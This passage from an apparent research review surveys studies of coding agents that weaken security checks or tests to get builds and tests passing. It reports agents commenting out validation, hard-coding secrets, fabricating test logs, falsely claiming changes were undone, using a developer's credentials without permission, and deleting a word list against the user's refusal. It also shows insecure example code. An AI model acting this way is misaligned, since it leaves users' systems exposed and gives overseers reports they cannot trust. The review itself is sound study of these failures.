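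## Experiments that check security after the tests pass

A more common kind of experiment gives agents ordinary programming or repair work and looks for vulnerabilities once the code passes functional checks. Most of these experiments inspect only the finished code. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, reports that 57% of one agent's solutions worked but only 11.8% were secure. The agent was adding missing features, so the gap measures protections it left out rather than existing ones it weakened. To find out whether agents make code less secure while trying to get checks to pass, researchers also need to know how secure the code was at the start.

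### Seven agent frameworks and 170 hidden failures

For *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, researchers at Tampere University gave 150 Python tasks to each of seven open-source agent frameworks. All seven ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Four divide the work among several agents with roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and the other three use a single agent. In 85 of the tasks, the frameworks had to write a secure version of a flawed snippet, and in the other 65 they had to repair a real vulnerability in an open-source project.

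The agents produced 1,030 usable results, which the researchers checked at four levels:

1. The code has to parse.
2. It has to pass the available functional checks, such as loading its libraries and running any tests that came with the task.
3. Bandit, a scanner for insecure Python, must find no high-severity problem.
4. A score that estimates how easily somebody could exploit the code must stay below 15.

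One of the researchers read each of the 252 results that passed the first two levels but failed the third or fourth. The team confirmed 170 of them as real failures, about one in six of all results.

The score at the fourth level comes from pattern matching. Suppose the task was to stop a web application from putting a visitor's input into a system command, and the agent left the command in place. The visitor's input adds 4 points. The command adds 10, multiplied by 1.5 because the two occur together and by 1.3 because the task named this flaw. The original flaw is still there, which adds another 10, for a total of 33.5. Each kind of safeguard the scoring program detects then takes off 2 points, up to 10.

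This formula is much better at finding dangerous calls than at finding missing checks. Deleting all the input validation raises the score by only 2 points, and deleting a login check leaves no dangerous call for a pattern to match. The study could therefore have missed security-weakening edits, so a low count would be weak evidence that they are rare.

| What went wrong | Cases | Share | Most common place |
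|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 82 | 48.2% | Calls to dangerous functions |
| Introduced flaw | 52 | 30.6% | Configuration |
| Incomplete defence | 36 | 21.2% | Handling of user input |

In about half of the omissions, the agent kept a dangerous call that it should have replaced. One agent added a length check and renamed some variables but still ran a shell command built from outside input. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. In one incomplete defence, the agent tried to restrict visitors to a folder by comparing file paths as plain text, which can accept `/srv/invoices-old` because it begins with `/srv/invoices`. In both groups, the flaw was usually already in the code the agent received, so the agent had failed to fix it. Only the introduced flaws are evidence that an agent made the code worse.

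### The introduced flaws, and the reviewer agents that missed them

Of the 52 introduced flaws, 32 were in configuration. Many came from ChatDev and MetaGPT, two multi-agent frameworks that write build scripts, container definitions and settings files alongside the repair. The researchers rated 46 of the 52 as medium severity and none as critical. Typical examples were information leaks and open redirects, where a link on a trusted site sends the visitor to an address an attacker chose.

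In ten cases the agent wrote a secret, such as a signing key or a password, directly into the code. The login logic around it was often correct. In the invoice application, `read_claims` would still check every signature, but anybody who could read the source could forge a token. These cases are the most likely to be shortcuts, because a program stops with an error when its key is missing, and pasting one in clears the error. The study doesn't record whether the agents hit such an error first. In one more case, an agent's new test code brought back a vulnerability that the project had already fixed.

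Under the three-part test, an introduced flaw counts as a shortcut only if it also cleared a failure. In 28 of the 52 cases, the flaw first appeared in a design document, before the agents had written any code that could fail a test. That leaves 24 possible shortcuts, or about 2% of all results. The study doesn't show that any of them cleared a failure, so none is a confirmed shortcut.

In most of the multi-agent cases, a reviewer agent had looked at the work, but reviewers rarely raised the problem. In one task, the planner split a request into reading a file and formatting the response, but left out the rule that visitors must not access files outside a certain folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the program after confirming that it did everything it was supposed to do. Flaws in the extra configuration files were even easier to miss, because usually no agent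 was assigned to check those files.

However, all 170 cases are flaws that survived to the end, so the sample leaves out any flaw that a reviewer agent caught and the engineer fixed. The study is good evidence of how reviewer agents fail, but it can't show how often they do.

In 26 of the study's tasks, three or more frameworks made the same mistake, and these tasks account for 107 of the 170 failures. The cause may be GPT-4o-mini, which is far behind current models, or the tasks themselves. The researchers picked some tasks to fill gaps in their categories, so 30.6% isn't an estimate for agents in general. A second researcher independently classified 35 of the cases and agreed with the first on 27. The tasks were also small pieces of Python. An agent working in a large project, with old security controls and a full test suite, has many more chances to weaken something.

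### Network programs written with and without tests

Li and colleagues measured security more directly, by attacking the programs. Besides the packet reassembly programs and web forwarders described earlier, their 15 models wrote DNS resolvers (which look up the address behind a name) and firewalls. Each model wrote each program three times under each of three conditions:

| | No tests | Tests | Tests and security rules |
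|---|---|---|---|
| Description of what the program should do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short list of security properties (except for DNS) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shell, 5–8 public tests, up to three rounds of repair | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full security specification | No | No | Yes |

None of the public tests contained an attack. To make sure each attack tested one particular check, Li and colleagues wrote a secure program for each task. An attack had to fail against that program and succeed once they switched off the matching check. This is a much firmer basis for judging security than pattern matching.

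The tests made little difference to the typical model, but the worst result got worse for all four kinds of program:

| Successful attacks | Median model, no tests | Median model, tests | Worst model, no tests | Worst model, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS resolver | 24% | 26% | 33% | 37% |
| Packet reassembly | 2% | 0% | 9% | 88% |
| Web forwarder | 0% | 0% | 25% | 42% |
| Firewall | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |

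MiniMax-2.5's rise from 25% to 42% is only two more successful attacks out of 12. If tests made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about two times in three. The rate fell back to 25% when the model had both the tests and the security rules.

Li and colleagues' explanation, that repairs can open new weaknesses, also has a problem. Every program written with tests passed them the first time the test system ran them, so the system never sent one back for repair. The agent had a shell and may have repaired failures in its own session, but the attacks on the finished program can't show whether it did.

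The 88% comes from the three reassembly programs by Kimi-2.6 that passed every public test. Kimi-2.6 is a more striking case than MiniMax-2.5 because none of the 15 models, including Kimi-2.6, had a rate above 9% without tests. With tests and security rules, only 2 of 27 attacks on Kimi-2.6's programs succeeded.

Still, this compares only three programs with three others. If three of the six sessions would have left out the checks anyway, chance would put all three in the group with tests one time in 20, and 15 models with four kinds of program give about 60 comparisons where such a coincidence could occur. Repeating the experiment with 30 programs in each condition would settle whether the difference was due to chance. It would cost about $7, since Kimi-2.6's programs cost a median of $0.12 each.

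Two other things complicate the comparison. The agents with tests also had a shell, so the tests weren't the only difference. Broken programs can also look secure. The three DNS resolvers that MiniMax-2.5 wrote without tests crashed on every lookup and failed all 24 functional runs, while those it wrote with tests passed all of theirs. A resolver that never answers can't pass on a forged address, so attacks may succeed more often against programs written with tests simply because the programs work.

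The DNS results also include an omission that the public tests didn't catch. Each DNS answer includes a time limit for how long the resolver may keep it, and a secure resolver caps that limit so that a forged answer can't stay for months. The public tests checked that the resolver drops an answer when its time is up, but not that it applies a cap. Seven models wrote resolvers that accepted any time limit, even though their security specification included the cap.

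The study shows no weakenings under the three-part test because the agents wrote every program from scratch. An agent could have written a check in an early draft and deleted it to pass a test, but Li and colleagues attacked only the final versions.

### Comparing the same code before and after

The missing experiment would measure the same program's security before and after the agent works on it. For the invoice application, researchers could prepare 100 copies in which all the hidden security tests pass and one visible functional test fails. They would save each copy, let the agent work until the visible tests pass, and run the hidden tests again. Any hidden test that now fails would point to a security control that the agent removed or weakened.

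Researchers would have to count broken security controls separately from repaired ones. If some copies start out insecure, an agent might repair 12 controls and break 10, and the average would show a small improvement. They would also need a comparison group in which the agent edits the code without a failing test, since any large rewrite can remove a security check by accident. They would need the session log to see whether the edit that broke the control also made the test pass.

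*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an experiment with a similar design, but on ordinary bugs. In 449 repair tasks, models revised their code using automatically generated tests while other tests stayed hidden.

| Patches that passed the generated tests | Failed the hidden tests at first | Failed the hidden tests after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50 of 229 (21.8%) | 64 of 251 (25.5%) |
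| GPT-4o | 58 of 176 (33.0%) | 71 of 198 (35.9%) |

Revision produced 22 more passing patches for Claude and 22 more for GPT-4o, but it also increased the number of passing patches that failed the hidden tests by 14 and 13, respectively. If the models didn't change patches that already passed, more than half of the new passes were wrong. The hidden tests checked whether the bug was fixed and everything else still worked, so these results don't show how often the failures involved security.

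### Repeated rewriting, with and without a test gate

Three studies have tracked the security of the same code through repeated rewriting. The earliest, *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025), involved no tests. It started with ten secure programs in C and Java and asked GPT-4o to improve each one ten times in a row, using four kinds of prompt. After five rounds, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. When asked to make a memory allocation function faster, the model removed the bounds check in the first round. Prompts for better security led to fewer vulnerabilities (38) than prompts for new features (158), but they still added some. The study covers only ten starting programs and one old model, but it suggests that rewriting alone can remove security controls, so tests aren't necessarily the cause when controls disappear during test-driven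 work.

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, compared rewriting with and without tests. GPT-5 Nano rewrote 24 short programs, which had working defences and 5 to 20 tests each, over ten rounds. The researchers accepted every rewrite in one version of the experiment and only those that passed the tests in another. Claude Opus 4.5 then reviewed the code from before and after for security weaknesses that a scanner would miss.

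Without the test gate, 12.5% of the sequences ended with more such weaknesses than they began with, compared with 22.9% with the gate. Assuming 96 sequences in each version, that is 12 sequences compared with 22. By a standard test, a gap this large would occur 6% to 9% of the time if the gate made no difference, so it may be luck. A scanner found almost no difference between the two versions (11.5% and 10.4%). If the effect is real, the gate could be favoring rewrites that drop a validation step, because they may pass the tests more easily than rewrites that keep the step and get it slightly wrong. The result is no evidence that passing functional tests protects security.

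Chen and colleagues also give examples of the losses. A model deleted a function called `validate_user_input` when asked to simplify the code. It replaced specific error handling with a handler that silently ignores every exception when asked for better performance, and it added a path around the permission checks when asked for an administrator shortcut. These edits meet the first two parts of the three-part test, since a control existed and the model weakened it. They don't meet the third, because each edit answered a user's request and cleared no failure, and the request for an administrator shortcut more or less asked for the weakening.

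Results may well differ when the visible tests cover security. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) gave models such tests before they wrote any code. The share of programs that passed hidden functional and security tests rose by 19.3 percentage points on average, although it fell in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) uses a before-and-after comparison to decide which repairs to accept. The system runs a functional test and a security test on each proposed repair, and keeps the repair only if it makes one of them pass without breaking the other.

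### Cloud configuration through five rounds of repair

*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) is the largest before-and-after study. In the study, models wrote Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, storage and permissions in text files. After each attempt, one tool checked whether the file was valid and another, Checkov, checked it against a list of security rules. The models then received the errors and tried again, up to five times. Agyekum and Santos kept every version, which gave them 4,440 pairs of consecutive versions to compare.

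On an inclusive count, 24.8% of the repairs lost at least one security check that had passed before, compared with 5.2% on a strict count. The counts differ when, for example, a file describes two encrypted storage areas and the repair leaves only one encrypted. The inclusive count treats this as a loss, but the strict count doesn't, because the encryption check still passes for one of them. Agyekum and Santos consider the strict figure more defensible. But an unencrypted storage area is a real exposure, so the true rate is probably somewhere between the two.

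Most losses came from restructuring, in which the model added, removed or renamed whole blocks and dropped a security setting in the process. Repairs that lost a check changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. Explicit deletion of a security setting accounted for 40 of the 1,103 repairs that lost a check on the inclusive count and 19 of the 231 on the strict count, or between 0.4% and 0.9% of all repairs. The real number could be higher, because the classifier checked for restructuring first and looked for deleted settings only in the remaining repairs. Nobody checked its labels by hand.

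In Agyekum and Santos's comparison, repairs that turned an invalid file into a valid one lost a security check 28.1% of the time, compared with 23.3% for repairs between two valid files. On the strict count, the difference was no longer statistically significant by their threshold. This is weak evidence that getting a file to validate reduces its security somewhat.

Accidental losses were probably more common in this experiment than in a coding agent's work, because the models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large) often rewrote much of the file, while an agent can change a single line. But the set-up also favored security, because the instructions asked for secure configurations and Checkov reported every loss in the next round. Of the lost checks, 36.6% came back later, mostly in the next version. In a loop that reports only functional errors, nothing would prompt a model to restore them.

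Checkov also provided both the feedback and the measure of success, a common weakness in this research. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, gives an example in which GPT-4's security gain was 32.7 points on the scanner that guided the repairs but 10.2 points when the researchers added a second scanner. The review also cites a study by Blyth and colleagues in which 5% of repair rounds introduced new vulnerabilities.

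Of the results from these experiments, the 19 strict deletions come closest to a count of security-weakening shortcuts. In each one, a check passed, the model deleted a security setting, and the check then failed. Agyekum and Santos didn't report whether the same edit also cleared an error, but their records contain the code and check results for every round, so someone could find out.

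## Traces of real use: pull requests and session logs

Developers who work with agents leave two kinds of record that researchers can study. A pull request contains the changed lines, a description, the reviewers' comments and usually the results of the automated checks. A session log contains the developer's requests and the agent's replies that led to the change, and often the commands the agent ran and their output.

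Usually only the log shows the failure that an edit cleared, so the two records reveal different things about the same shortcut:

| What the agent did | Pull request | Session log |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the expiry check | The new line | The failed test, the edit and the green run |
| Inverted an existing test | The old and new expected values | Also the failure that prompted the change |
| Weakened a test it had written an hour earlier | Only the final version | Every version |
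| Committed with `--no-verify` | The access key in the code | The command that skipped the hook |
| Removed a check, then restored it | Nothing | Both edits |

Much of what agents write never reaches a pull request. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of session logs linked to the resulting commits, only about 60% of the agents' output survived into committed code. Most of the research still uses pull requests, because few developers publish their logs, while GitHub has hundreds of thousands of agent pull requests.

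### Who adds tests and who deletes them

If agents routinely deleted tests that got in their way, their pull requests should delete more tests than human ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano et al., 2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that show signs of a coding agent, such as branch names and co-author lines, with 95,759 that don't. All come from 391 Java projects that had both kinds. The second group may include some unmarked agent work.

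An earlier study by Milanese and others found that agents and people included tests at similar rates, 42.9% and 40.0%. The totals in the new study are also close, with 60.1% of agent pull requests and 59.4% of human ones changing test code. However, agents do more of their work in projects where tests seldom change. When Milanese and colleagues compared pull requests of the same size within the same project, the agents' share was 55.0% and the human share 45.8%.

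Agents added a new test in about 7 to 10 more of every 100 pull requests than people did, and modified an existing test in about 5 to 8 fewer. They also deleted tests less often:

| Pull requests that delete at least one test | Agent | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that change only tests | 4.6% | 8.1% |
| Mixed pull requests, tests of the code that changed | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| Mixed pull requests, other tests | 4.6% | 7.2% |

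This counts against the idea that agents simply delete whatever fails. It doesn't show that their deletions are harmless, because the figures don't include the reasons for them. Older research cited by Milanese and colleagues found that people often delete a test because the code it tested no longer exists. Agents could delete fewer of these outdated tests than people do and still delete more inconvenient ones. Developers may also tend to give agents tasks that call for new tests.

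The comparison covers only merged pull requests, so it leaves out any deleted test that led a reviewer to reject the change. Reviewers may not catch many of these, though, since the median agent pull request in this data was merged after 0.6 hours, compared with 9.7 hours for the median human one.

Haque, Ingale and Csallner (2026), in *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?*, found even shorter times for OpenAI's Codex in AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. In projects with more than 100 GitHub stars, half of the Codex pull requests that touched tests closed within about a minute of opening, and 85% of them were merged. The developer may have read the change in Codex beforehand, but a colleague would hardly have had time to notice an inverted assertion.

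Haque and colleagues also found that the share of agent pull requests that touch tests rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. They don't count deleting a test file as touching it, so a pull request whose only test change is deleting a file counts as having no tests.

Haque and colleagues also found that commits made after the initial submission changed test files again in 4% of Codex's pull requests with tests and in 59% of those by Devin, an agent from Cognition. If a pipeline check fails and the agent responds by weakening a test, the edit would appear in these later commits. The history of a Devin pull request may therefore show more of the agent's trial and error than that of a Codex one, where most of it isn't recorded. They couldn't tell whether an agent or a person made the later commits.

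### Tests that agents weaken in place

An agent can disable a test without deleting it. Milanese and colleagues compared the assertions in each modified test before and after the pull request. Agents removed or rewrote at least one assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, compared with 13.9% for people. Agents added at least one assertion in 23.5%, compared with 19.6% for people.

These counts don't show whether a test became stronger or weaker. A rewritten assertion counts as one removal and one addition, so the total number of assertions stays the same. If an agent changes the expected status for reading another customer's invoice from 403 to 200, the counts are the same as if it had corrected a 200 to a 403.

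Milanese and colleagues also counted tests that had a check before the pull request and none afterwards. This happened to 458 of the 57,858 tests that agents modified (0.79%) and to 1,658 of the 336,752 that people modified (0.49%). The raw rate is about 1.6 times as high for agents, but a few projects account for most of the losses. Once the analysis allows for differences between projects, in a typical project agents lose checks less often than people do, though in an estimated 22% of projects they lose them more often. Some of the lost checks may have moved into helper functions, which the count ignores. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they can't tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

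I'd expect the skipped test to be a larger gap.

A test marked as skipped keeps its assertions, so it doesn't count as having lost them. The figures also don't separate security tests from others, although the data are public and 458 tests are few enough to read by hand.

Agents may also leave a test alone when they should update it. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and others in which Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode could repair failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour. For example, if a developer shortens the life of a login token from a day to 15 minutes, a test that sends a two-day-old token still passes, so no failure prompts the agent to tighten it.

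### Code that no test runs

Coverage is the share of a program's executable lines that run during the tests. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, started with 4,882 agent pull requests from AIDev, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. Of the 4,387 that changed program code, 49.6% also changed tests. They ran the test suites of the projects they could build, with and without the agent's test changes, and recorded which of the agent's new lines ran.

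| | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests measured | 213 | 1,664 |
| New lines that the existing tests ran | 61.5% | 27.0% |
| New `try`/`catch` lines that no test ran | 86.0% of 43 | 81.0% of 1,356 |
| New lines raising an exception that no test ran | 67.5% of 80 | 82.3% of 536 |

In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the existing tests ran none of the new lines. Among pull requests that changed both code and tests, the agent's test changes increased coverage in only 35.9% of the Java ones and 22.5% of the Python ones.

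Low test coverage makes it easy to lose a security control by accident, for instance while reorganising code, because tests can't detect the loss of a line they never run. If no test in the invoice application sent a payment message, an agent could delete the signature check on `/payments` and every test would still pass.

It explains shortcuts less well, because a control that no test runs can't make a test fail, so the agent has less reason to weaken it. The danger is greater when the error comes from outside the tests. Suppose the agent starts the application by hand, the tax office's test server presents its self-signed certificate, and the agent clears the error with `verify=False`. If no test makes that call, the suite gives the same result with or without the change.

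High coverage wouldn't be enough either, since tests that always log in will run the login check but would still pass if it were removed. The percentages are therefore an upper limit on how much of the new code the tests could guard. They are also calculated only from lines that agents added, so they don't reflect deleted checks.

Pull requests from people also have poor test coverage. In the Java pull requests that Milanese and colleagues could run, all of which changed tests, the test suite executed 51.3% of the new lines written by agents and 48.1% of those written by people, a difference that could be due to chance.

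Dipongkor and colleagues found that agents deleted 82 tests and added 31 in Java pull requests where the agent's test changes didn't improve coverage and coverage wasn't already complete. This seems to contradict the finding that agents delete fewer tests, but deleting tests can't raise coverage, so choosing pull requests without a gain also selects for deletions. There were at most 41 such pull requests, and a few large clean-ups could account for most of the 82 deletions.

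The figures for `try`/`catch` lines are these studies' closest evidence on exception handlers that let a request through. Tests seldom run such code, so a handler that accepts unsigned payments could easily go unnoticed. The figures don't measure how many handlers swallow an error from a security control.

Counting broad exception handlers in agents' code wouldn't settle that, because people write them too. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) describes an earlier survey of 19 bad exception-handling habits in 16 Java and C# projects. All 19 were widespread, and catching too general a type of exception was among the five most common. A useful count would need a human comparison group and some way to tell what each handler was suppressing.

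### Excess permissions and disabled checks

The studies described so far look at tests. In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala looked for security problems directly in 4,022 agent pull requests from AIDev. They covered files where a small change can do a lot of damage, such as pipeline settings, cloud configuration, files that hold secrets, and shell scripts. They gave the added lines to two language models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, and asked them to label any security smell, a pattern that suggests a risk. A smell counted if either model reported it.

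The models found 8,701 smells, and 38.9% of the pull requests had at least one.

| Category | Examples | Smells |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Outside tools installed without a fixed version | 7,160 |
| Excess permissions | World-writable files, containers that run as administrator | 835 |
| Secrets | Passwords and keys in the code | 294 |
| Weak settings | Debug mode, disabled encryption | 163 |
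| Open network access | Services that accept connections from anywhere | 153 |
| Unprotected connections | Unencrypted addresses, disabled TLS | 96 |

The shortcuts in the invoice application would fall into several rows. `chmod -R 777` belongs under excess permissions, and disabling certificate checks belongs under unprotected connections. A scan silenced with `|| true` fits none of the six descriptions. Most of the total comes from the supply-chain row, where a missing version number is usually an omission.

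Sakib and colleagues checked the models' labels against human labels on 376 changes. Of the smells the models flagged, 90.8% were also in the human labels, and the models found 77.5% of the smells in the human labels. That is good enough for rough totals, though labels for the rare categories could be less accurate than average.

But the method can't show that an agent weakened anything. It examines only added lines, so a new file with loose permissions looks the same as an old file that an agent loosened. It also misses weakenings that only delete lines. For example, many container definitions include a line that switches from the administrator to an ordinary account, and deleting it leaves the program running as administrator. The study also didn't compare these pull requests with human ones, so the 835 cases of excess permissions could be more or fewer than people would have produced.

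A pull request can contain commits from both an agent and a developer, so the developer may have written a dangerous line in an "agent" pull request. Of the 272 secrets that remained after a check of the labels, 74 were genuine credentials, and people had introduced 67.6% of those. Reviewers or security tools warned about only 14 of the 74.

*SWE-chat* compares agent and human commits. Semgrep, a scanner that searches for known insecure patterns, found vulnerabilities in commits written almost entirely by agents at about 3.8 times the rate in commits written by people alone. Differences in developers and tasks may explain some of the gap, and the count includes vulnerabilities caused by omissions.

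*Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) studies what agents set out to do in security-related pull requests and how closely people reviewed the work. These pull requests would be a sensible place to look for removed controls, since general samples contain so few changes to security code.

### Sessions in which the developer objected

Session logs could supply the missing failure, but the largest study of them looked instead for episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects, including 5,785 sessions from *SWE-chat*. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed these episodes. An episode counted only if the developer corrected the agent or complained. A second pass discarded claims that the quoted conversation didn't support, which cut 29,896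 episodes to 16,118. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine.

GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes into categories, and an episode could belong to more than one. None of the categories is for weakened tests or security controls. A shortcut in the invoice application could end up in several of them:

| Category | Share of episodes | A shortcut that would fit |
|---|---|---|
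| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | The developer said to leave the login code alone, and the agent exempted a page from it |
| Misreported its work | 22.58% | The agent skipped a test and said that it passed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | The agent's new handler accepted unsigned payments |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | Asked to fix one file's permissions, the agent opened the whole folder |

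The 38.33% is a share of complaints, not sessions, and most of the constraints had nothing to do with security. Tang and colleagues' examples include agents that kept asking for confirmation after being told not to, or turned a small database change into a full migration. In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent also broke a constraint, typically by claiming to have met a condition that it hadn't.

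The appendix gives one full example for each of the seven main categories, and none shows an agent weakening a security control. In the example closest to security, a developer wanted customers to log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing data, but they didn't loosen anyone's access. In another example, the agent misunderstood a function and wrote a new test for it with the wrong expected year. The developer reported the failure, but the agent hadn't weakened any working test.

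Counting an episode only when the developer objects is a reasonable way to avoid guessing what people wanted, but it leaves out the shortcuts that matter most. If an agent makes a failing test pass by switching off the expiry check, the developer sees the test pass and sees no reason to complain, so the session looks like a success. Shortcuts that hide the problem well are therefore less likely to be counted.

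Some shortcuts would also be hard for the reader model to detect. Tang and colleagues shortened long agent turns by keeping only the beginning and the end, with as few as 500 characters per turn in very long sessions, so a one-line change such as `verify=False` in the middle of a turn could disappear. Some logs contain only what the agent told the developer, without its commands and edits.

The same bias affects the estimate of harm. Tang and colleagues found that in 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only effort or trust, and that just 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. A disabled check does no visible damage on the day of the edit, and no session log would record whether an attacker later exploited it.

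The number of episodes per developer message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, so agents were improving overall, but broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of the remaining episodes. Broken constraints accounted for 49.49% of episodes in command-line sessions and 32.26% in code-editor sessions. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than following a developer's rules. This fits the reward-gap argument, but their logs contain no information about training.

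Agents rarely correct problems unprompted. Only 9.33% of the episodes had a visible resolution, and in 91.49% of those the agent corrected the problem after the developer pushed back. In *SWE-chat*, agents asked a clarifying question in only 3% of turns, and errors were usually discovered only when users inspected the output.

Researchers could still find shortcuts that nobody noticed by searching the logs for test results instead of complaints. A program could look for a command that fails, then an edit to a security setting or a negative test, then the same command succeeding. People would read the matches to rule out legitimate fixes, such as giving the payment test its own secret. *SWE-chat* links each session to its commits, so researchers could also check whether the weaker version reached the project. Developers who discover such an edit weeks later are probably more likely to file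 a GitHub issue against the tool than to return to the old session to object, and none of these studies would count that issue.

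## What developers report

Developers who find a weakened check after a session can report it, usually in an issue on the tool's GitHub page or in a blog post. These reports describe real projects, and some include the agent's edit or its explanation. They can show that shortcuts happen but not how often, because nobody knows how many sessions led to no complaint.

### 547 failures on GitHub

Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, collected 16,586 issues from the GitHub pages of 13 AI models and tools, including Claude Code. Three language models voted on which issues described a safety failure, leaving 789. Three people read those and kept 547, discarding set-up errors, feature requests and harmless bugs. Safety here means avoiding unintended harm during ordinary work, so the collection includes deleted files and surprise cloud bills as well as security problems.

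Of the 547 incidents, 326 were rated high or critical in severity. Security was breached in 101 incidents, data was lost in 170 and a system was degraded in 411, and one incident could count in several categories. Over 65% of the incidents happened while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring software.

Agents run into the most errors in those tasks, so one would look for shortcuts there. But they may just be the most common tasks. Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that the risk per task can't be calculated from a collection of failures, although they also argue that giving agents more freedom to change things makes severe failures more likely.

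Their labels for what went wrong come closer to the question. An incident could get more than one label:

| Label | What the agent did | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization bypass | Got around limits on what it was allowed to do | 100 |
| Deception | Claimed to have done something, without evidence that it had | 86 |
| Fabrication | Forged evidence, such as a test log | 53 |
| False assurance | Presented a flawed or unchecked solution as sound | 50 |
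| Insecure practices | Wrote working code that breaks basic security rules | 41 |
| Evasive repair | Hid an error or a failing test instead of fixing the cause | 13 |

"Authorization bypass" here means that an agent broke limits placed on it, not that it removed a login check from an application. In the paper's example, an agent left the folder it was supposed to stay in and changed the source code of a separate project. That is a serious failure, but it did not weaken the application's own controls.

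Evasive repair, the closest match to a shortcut, accounts for only 13 of the incidents (2.4%). It covers any hidden failure, including those in code unrelated to security, so as few as one of the 13 may be a security-weakening shortcut.

Hasan and Biswas also list "reward exploitation" as a contributing cause in 122 incidents, meaning the agent seemed to pursue a stand-in for success, such as a build that compiles. The annotators had to infer causes from users' complaints, which rarely include a full record of the session. When the researchers looked more closely at 15 incidents, they attributed nine to the model and six to the software around it.

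The three labels for false claims of success add up to 189. The paper treats this as 189 incidents, though some may have more than one of the labels. A separate count of agents' behaviour gives 60 fabrications during bug fixing alone, more than the 53 in the table, so these figures are best read as approximate.

False claims make a shortcut harder to catch. In one issue, a developer told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add new code and leave the existing code alone. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then said it had undone the change and that a comparison showed no differences. The developer found out because the system wouldn't start. If the agent had switched off an expiry check instead, the system would still have started.

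### The commented-out validation

One of the 13 evasive repairs is issue 5854 on the Claude Code page, from 2025. Its title complains that Claude prefers "the easy way out at any cost". Hasan and Biswas describe the case three times, and the descriptions differ:

- As an example of medium severity, it is a case of getting past failing tests by commenting out security logic.
- In their table of failure types, the agent cleared a type-mismatch error by commenting out "the broken validation logic" and leaving TODO notes in its place.
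- In their discussion of causes, the agent had the job of resolving type mismatches and later admitted, "I was taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of properly fixing the issues".

A type mismatch occurs when code supplies one kind of data where another is expected, such as text instead of a number. Some languages refuse to build a program that contains one. Suppose that the program that emails the invoices is written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with such checks, and that it makes sure an invoice belongs to the user before sending it. The user's number arrives as text, and the build stops:

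```
Argument of type 'string' is not assignable to parameter of type 'number'.
```

An edit like the one in the issue would be:

```typescript
// TODO: fix types
// if (!ownsInvoice(user.id, invoice)) throw new Error("forbidden");
send(invoice, user.email);
```

Commenting out the ownership check removes the compiler error, but the program then sends any invoice to anyone who requests it. The correct fix is to convert the user ID to a number with `ownsInvoice(Number(user.id), invoice)`.

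The real case probably meets two parts of the three-part test, because the agent disabled existing code and did so to clear a test or build error. It is unclear whether the disabled validation was a security control, since validation can block an attacker's input or just check that a date has the right format. Only one of the paper's three descriptions mentions security.

The agent's confession doesn't help with this, because it mentions only "code". It is also weak evidence of motive, since a model may simply agree with an angry developer who accuses it of cheating.

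If commenting out security logic counts as medium severity, the headline figure of 326 high and critical incidents excludes the paper's clearest example of a shortcut. Most of those incidents involved damage that people could see, such as deleted files and crashed systems.

### Two issues that look like shortcuts

In issue 9637, a developer asked Claude Code to debug part of a web service that was returning an authorization error. The agent searched the developer's machine for credentials, found some in a file called `.env.server`, and put them into a test request. The secrets ended up in logs outside the machine. In the invoice application, which had the same kind of error, the agent could clear the 401 by exempting the page from the login check.

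A control existed before the session, but the agent didn't weaken it, so the case fails the second part of the test. The service still refused anyone without credentials, and the agent got in with real ones that it had no permission to use. An analysis of the code changes alone would find nothing wrong. To fix the problem, the developer has to replace the leaked secrets rather than restore a check.

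In issue 7525, a developer was building a filter to block offensive usernames, which required a list of offensive words. The agent mistook the list for offensive content and deleted it, even though the developer had selected "No" when asked for permission. This removed an unfinished protection, but no test or build had failed. Hasan and Biswas attribute the deletion to the model's overly sensitive safety training.

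Some developers describe agents taking shortcuts to get past failures, but don't give a specific case. In *Mitigating Claude Code Reward Hacking issues*, nessimbena complains that Claude Code catches errors silently so that tests pass, tests with made-up data when the real data fails, and removes features that cause errors. The post doesn't mention security controls.

### The trial at Columbia

Vibe coding means describing a program in plain language and accepting the agent's code without reading it. In January 2026, Columbia University's DAPLab research lab published the results of building more than 15 applications this way with five tools: Claude, Cline, Cursor, Replit and V0. The results reflect the tools as of November 2025, when Claude and Cline both ran Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers recorded every failure, from misplaced buttons to crashes, and sorted hundreds of them into nine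 patterns.

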